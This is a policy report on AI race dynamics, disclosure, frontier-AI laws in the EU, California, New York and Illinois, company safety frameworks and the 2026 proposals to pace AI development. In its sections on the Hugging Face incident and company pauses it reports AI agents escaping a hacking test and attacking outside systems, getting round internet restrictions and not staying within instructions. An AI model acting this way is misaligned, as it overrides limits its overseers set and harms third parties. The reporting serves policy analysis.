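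A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing its research early on and becoming secretive later, as OpenAI did. But Bostrom notes that nobody can rely on a developer's openness as a promise to share advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. His main objection to openness assumes that the leading developer would use its lead to work on safety, which it might not do.

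### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines the disclosure of capabilities with a model based on that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). The performance of each of two countries is again its capability minus its safety level, and the winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

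In the older model the better performer always wins. Here luck matters too, and a country's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × d)),

where d is its lead in performance and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If two countries are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% when m is 10, but only to about 52% when m is 1. Countries therefore take few risks when m is low, whatever they know about each other.

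The effect of disclosure is easiest to see when the better performer always wins and each country thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. A country that knows only its own capability then chooses a safety level of half that capability, up to a maximum of 1. If both capabilities are public, the highest safety level the leader can choose without risking a loss is equal to its lead, as in the 2016 model. The table applies these rules to a leader with a capability of 1.

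| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if capabilities are secret | Risk if they are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |

Disclosing capabilities makes a close race much more dangerous, but it removes the danger when the rival is too far behind to catch up. If each country's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3, the average risk is about 15% with secrecy and 30% with disclosure. The risk is higher with disclosure because highly capable countries that would have been careful under secrecy learn that a rival is close.

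This ranking reverses when luck matters more. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6. A country that learns its rival is close gains less by cutting corners, while a country that learns its rival is far behind can still be careful. They also find that the risk is never higher when countries don't know their own capabilities than when they do, because a country without that knowledge can't tell whether taking a risk would help it.

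They expect decisiveness to increase as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942, scientists could forecast roughly when they would finish. If AI follows this pattern, disclosing capabilities is safer early in a race than just before the end. This is close to Bostrom's view of publishing code.

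The historical examples fit the model less well. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built them rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This shows that secrecy can cause a race, but the danger came from having more missiles, whereas in the model it comes from building a new technology carelessly. The model also leaves out preventive attacks, so it cannot be used to test Sarah Kreps's claim that states are more likely to fight if they cannot see each other's progress.

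Disclosing how good a country's AI is can also have a different effect from disclosing whether the country has stopped developing it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would each stop if they knew the others had stopped. When they cannot observe this reliably, each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first. Verifying a pause could therefore reduce the danger even where revealing test scores would increase it.

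Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a trade in which a leading country shares some discoveries and a lagging one agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. They find that when being first is very valuable, the trade works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large.

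### Security against theft and the need for reassurance

A trained AI model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of billions of dollars of work. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware. It also describes five levels of security. The highest should stop most attacks by the most capable states, but the report concludes that developers could not yet reach it in 2024.

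Better security makes it easier for the leading developer to be cautious, because a rival cannot erase its lead by stealing the model. But many of the measures that stop spies also keep out inspectors. The developer would disconnect its data centres from outside networks, let fewer people see the model and tell each employee only what they need to know. Fewer employees could then notice a danger and warn a regulator, and a rival government could observe only that the site is guarded and uses a lot of electricity.

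Inspectors also add to the risk of theft. If a developer gives 20 outsiders access and each has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The developer can reduce this risk by letting inspectors test a model on site without copying it, but they may then miss whatever the developer does not show them.

Bostrom considers a compromise in which developers disclose their capabilities only to selected audiences. Some already do this. OpenAI and Anthropic have let British and American government institutes test models before release, and Anthropic let METR examine its research. Other plans would place evaluators permanently inside companies or legally require developers to report to regulators. In 1940, Breit's committee similarly let a small group of experts read research that the public could not.

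Companies may redact much of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report, so the public still has to trust whoever sees all of it. A foreign government has even less reason to be satisfied. Chinese officials might not believe an American auditor who said an American company was being careful, and the US government would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors check for themselves.

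## Laws and company pledges written for future models

California and the European Union now require developers to tell officials about some dangers in their models, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Anthropic also chose to let METR examine its secret research. Developers have published rules for themselves, promising safeguards if their models gain certain abilities. Many of these laws and promises concern abilities that no model had when they were written.

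### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma for regulators. While a technology is new, a government can easily redirect it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

The EU has faced both problems. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but none for general-purpose models. ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, appeared nineteen months later, and negotiators had to add rules for these models late in the process. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent came after many people had already been harmed in this way. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans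 non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock suggest that governments prepare to regulate AI, instead of regulating it now or leaving it to the market. A government would learn to test models itself, protect employees who reveal dangers, write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and require developers to report on their models. Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI could arrive within about ten years and that building a competent regulator takes a long time.

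Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI becomes dangerous in the next few years. If it does, it would cause $100 billion of harm without strict rules and $50 billion with them. The rules would cost $20 billion in lost innovation, and building up a regulator would cost $1 billion. The table gives the total cost of each policy in billions of dollars.

| Policy | If no danger appears | If danger appears | Expected cost |
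|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Build up a regulator, and impose strict rules only if danger appears | 1 | 71 | 8 |
| Impose strict rules now | 20 | 70 | 25 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss of the policies here, but only if the regulator notices the danger in time. If the regulator has only a 50% chance of doing so, the expected loss from preparing rises to 9.5, barely below that of doing nothing.

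Officials could also misuse their new powers to punish a company they dislike, by demanding its secret research or delaying a release. The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. In the example, a 10% chance of misuse that does $30 billion of damage would raise the expected cost of preparing to $11 billion and make doing nothing the better choice. Powers that officials rarely use at first could also grow into a slow approval process that holds back useful products.

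Winter and Bullock expect their measures to place only negligible burdens on companies, which is plausible for reporting but less so for compulsory testing. They also argue that if transformative AI may come soon, almost anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth doing. That argument is too broad, because a supporter of strict rules could also use it.

### How compute thresholds work

A law about future models has to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. Most such laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters (the numbers it learns) by the word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion word fragments needs

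6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations.

A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector could roughly check the figure from the number of chips and how long they ran. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip per hour, this costs about $140 million.

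President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, the leading public model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25, so the order was aimed at the next generation. EU negotiators, writing their rules at about the same time, chose 10^25, which was low enough to cover GPT-4 as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of these laws, finds that Biden's number was a benchmark for the Europeans and remains the reference point for most state bills, although Trump revoked the order in 2025. Both numbers were practical ways to separate the largest models from the rest, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either threshold.

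A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. In 2024 researchers working with Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a developer could produce the same ability sixteen months later with 5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. After about three years, the compute needed would be below the European threshold too. Developers can also get more ability from less training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a model work longer on each question. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the thresholds.

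Outsiders also struggle to tell which models a threshold covers. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26: GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. CSIS concluded from this list that California's law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. But New York expects Anthropic to register under the same threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a list of public estimates probably misses some models.

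Lawmakers have tried other triggers, alone or in combination.

| Trigger | Where it appears | Can a developer know in advance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU, California, New York | Yes | Efficient models can stay below it |
| Training cost | SB 1047, a Michigan bill | Roughly | Prices fall |
| Company revenue | California, New York, Illinois | Yes | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |
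| A regulator's decision about one model | EU | No | The regulator needs good information |
| Abilities found in tests | Company frameworks | No | Tests can miss them, and the developer often runs the tests |

The EU's AI Office can place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations in the strictest category if it judges the model dangerous enough. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

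### Europe's general-purpose rules meet a real incident

The EU requires developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25, they must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and covers dangers such as a model escaping human control. These duties cover future abilities because developers must check each new model for them, even if no earlier model had them.

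The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

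By then the Commission had a real incident to ask about. In July, around 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic reported similar escapes. Lawmakers had foreseen that a model might escape control, but they designed the AI Act mainly around the sale of models. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and these were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Act does not apply during tests but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge this interpretation in court.

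The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. An open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) objects that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to learn to check claims about compute and test results. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules yet.

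The EU has delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The official reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay applies to AI that companies already use, and the EU has kept its rules for the most advanced models.

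### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first and most ambitious American attempt at such a law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and accept liability for some harms. It also placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

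Newsom signed Wiener's much less strict SB 53 a year later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the provisions dropped from the old bill, including yearly independent audits and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Under the old bill, a developer that spent $500 million on computing for a model could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation, while the new law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

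SB 53 still addresses distant risks. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a plan for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These include a model evading its developer's control. The plan must also cover models that staff use inside the company, including the risk that one circumvents human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these internal risks. The summaries give officials some information about the gap between internal and public models.

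Lawmakers who plan for a catastrophe may overlook the smaller accidents that come first. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it.

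New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a new state office will supervise developers, with help from a research centre that evaluates models independently.

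Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly audit of whether each large developer complies with the law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state to do so. The audits start only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

| Law | Main duties that anticipate new abilities | Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Position in December 2026 |
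|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Test for and reduce serious risks, including loss of control | 2 to 15 days under the code | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California SB 1047 | Be able to shut models down; undergo audits | 72 hours | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Plan for loss of control and for dangers inside the company | 15 days | In force since January |
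| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with yearly audits | 15 days | Starts on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The three states mostly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. The Illinois audits address this weakness, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without judging whether the plan was good.

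### Company frameworks as conditional promises

The plans that these laws require began as voluntary safety frameworks. In a framework, a company promises that if a model reaches a certain ability, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The company usually designs the tests for that ability, interprets the results and can change the threshold.

Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities were growing faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. The promise required little of the company at the time, because Anthropic was small and its models were far from the higher levels.

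Anthropic's safety framework faced its first real test in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore released the model with the next level of protection, including filters for dangerous questions and stronger security. The framework led Anthropic to add safeguards it might otherwise have put off. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that run its models.

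In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported that the new version was meant to avoid slowing development, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new framework relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic appears never to have paused under the old promise. A promise that depends on rivals' progress is easier to keep, but it removes the restraint in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners, according to models by Armstrong and his colleagues.

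Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed its remaining thresholds. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could substantially help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the threshold for creating new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also dates from 2023, and its 2025 version has two main thresholds. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

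OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet tougher controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group can use the model's full abilities.

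The condition changed what OpenAI did, but it delayed the release by weeks at most. OpenAI wrote the safeguards, judged them adequate and gained the revenue from the release. The framework may not have been the only reason for the caution, since the attack on Hugging Face three weeks earlier had also given OpenAI reason to tighten controls. Both companies also paused some training that summer, largely in response to such accidents.

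California's SB 53 has given these promises some legal force since January 2026. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to make misleading claims about doing so. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because their promises are now enforceable. But a developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore lawfully drop its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

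### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Critics say that large AI companies have captured their regulators, so the rules serve the companies instead of the public. One version of this charge is that big companies ask for rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. A law that costs $5 million a year to follow would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. However, the three states exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties, so these laws do little to keep out start-ups.

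There is better evidence that companies weakened the rules. CSIS finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while bills that matched companies' existing practices became law. Early versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement amid industry opposition. SB 1047's shutdown requirement does not appear in the newer bills in California, New York or Illinois.

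Even so, companies and their trade groups did not simply write the laws. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported the bill and had published its own proposal for transparency rules. The industry's political spending is also divided. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state rules, began in 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

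Similar laws can also result from shared expertise. Many of the same researchers and campaign groups worked on the European code and the American bills, and CSIS notes that some of those groups had the same philanthropic funders. Developers know more than anyone else about testing their models, so a sensible regulator would borrow some of their methods. This makes it hard to tell regulatory capture from learning, though the removal of audits looks more like capture.

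The industry's largest campaign has been for a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its broad AI law in May 2026, after the department and xAI sued but before any court had ruled.

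### Fear of losing the race as a reason to deregulate

Supporters of the ban on state laws warned that without it America would lose the AI race to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", because a country gives up safety rules in the hope of staying ahead. He says the reasoning holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and being ahead without rules makes a country safer. If rival countries all reason this way, they can end up in the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model.

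Abiri rejects all three assumptions. First, he argues that AI spreads quickly, so a country would give up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. A supporter of deregulation could reply that a short lead makes every month more valuable. Second, he argues that clear rules can help innovation, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Third, he argues that weaker oversight would make it easier for enemies to obtain tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

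How much a rule slows a country's AI development depends on what the rule requires. If the government tests each new model for a month before release, customers wait a month, but researchers can keep working on the next model. Publishing a safety plan takes even less time. The fear of falling behind China is therefore a serious argument against a law that could halt training, but a weak one against the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois.

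The Trump administration became less sure after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, said the administration was considering an order to ensure that models with serious security implications were "proven safe" before release. The order issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models.

Congress may now go further, because Democrats won both chambers in November. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year limit on state action in the proposed federal law because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER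 Act's sponsors, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

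## The attempts of 2026 to slow AI development

State laws and company safety frameworks deal with one model at a time. In 2026 some people building AI asked for a way to slow the whole field, which they called "pacing the frontier". By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work for weeks at a time, but no law or treaty limited how fast a company could improve its models.

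### From the July letter to the White House accord

In a short statement published on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI helps to build better AI (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

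People who disagree about whether to slow AI development could still agree to prepare for a slowdown, since the tools would take time to build. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter for this reason in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may need pacing "at some point in the future".

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it was time to slow AI development, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023,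 when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to make AI much safer.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Altman agreed the industry should slow down and also promised to give evaluators access, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hassabis also expressed support. Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns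 without one.

The US and Chinese governments were both hostile at first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. None of these measures restricts how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

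### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The attack on Hugging Face led to the first pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The table's details of the summer pauses come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, and its details of OpenAI's September decisions come mostly from news agencies.

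| Company, 2026 | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models close to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack and concern about its next model's hacking skills |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests with outside partners, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training | Its own models' breaches of three organisations during tests |
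| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools | Until it had better safeguards | An agent that got round its internet restrictions, or earlier probing of government websites (reports differ) |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its instructions |
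| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Expected danger, by Anthropic's account |

OpenAI had evidently resumed much of its work by late November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company said the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these decisions after something had gone wrong. The shelved release is a partial exception, because OpenAI acted on a test before the public could use the model. Only Anthropic's November delay was mainly a precaution against a model that did not yet exist. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before pretraining began.

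UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, was moving over 100 more employees, and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. But smaller experiments continued, and Amodei conceded that they would make up for some of the lost time. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards are not ready by January, and doing so would make the delay more convincing.

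### Talks between the United States and China

On 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next day the White House announced regular talks with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

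Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

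The most specific result is an agreement between Trump and Xi that people must take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" operations. Limiting the agreement to major operations would allow much more automation. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had already agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether specialists from the two countries held the talks promised for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

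These agreements do not slow AI development, but the incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, American officials could tell Chinese officials that nobody had ordered the attack. The Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it, and would have more reason to if the United States had used the channel honestly before.

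### How pacing would work

Anyone who wants to slow AI deliberately has to decide what triggers the slowdown, which work it restricts and how to check that companies comply. They also need rivals to slow down. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggested using tests for dangerous abilities as the trigger. If a model failed, its developer would stop some of its work and notify other developers, who would stop similar work. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. Under this scheme, OpenAI's competitors would have paused related research after the July attack even if their own agents had behaved well. The scheme's weakness is that it gives companies a reason to avoid the tests or dispute the results.

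*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use less of their computing power to make models more capable, without waiting for a model to fail. Companies would first disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share it uses for research to make models more capable from 64% to 19%. It raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, such as safety, from 4% to 11%.

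Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster, by about a year. Even a large cut causes only a limited delay because total computing power keeps growing. Reducing research's share from 64% to 15% divides research computing by a little over four. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, its researchers will be back to their original amount in about a year, and their computing power will then grow as quickly as it did before the cap. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use it to agree on more lasting rules.

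Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. A government could limit how quickly the best models' perplexity falls. Companies would have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. The measure would also miss much of what models learn after pretraining, including many of the skills that make agents useful and dangerous.

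On 30 November OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Regulators or developers would raise the limit as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. But nobody has a reliable scale for measuring intelligence above the human level.

Amodei published a second essay the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a federal law that would make companies assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and pace progress more generally. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess a model before training it and before their own staff used it. These assessments would cover secret internal models, which rules about sales miss.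 A regulator could also ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

### Whether China would take the lead

Bessent says that American companies need to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind. If American developers were delayed by a year and Chinese developers were not, China would end up five or six months ahead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely on American progress. They train models on American models' answers and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. It adds that China's shortage of chips would make it harder to pull ahead, because each advance takes several times more computing power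 than the last.

The estimated American lead of 13 or 14 months is a good answer to the fear that any slowdown would give China the lead, but it supports only a limited slowdown. If Chinese developers worked entirely alone at today's pace, a one-year American delay would reduce that lead to one or two months. Amodei wants an extra year or two. The first year might be possible without China's cooperation, but the second probably would not be unless export controls also slowed China. The estimate is also uncertain, since nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without American models to follow.

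Companies could instead keep developing models at the same pace but test them for longer before release. Chinese developers would then have to wait longer to copy them, so the American lead might even grow. But this would not slow the development of dangerous models inside American companies.

### Whether the leading companies are protecting themselves

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November and announced its delay eleven days later. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new companies, which can less easily afford them than Anthropic.

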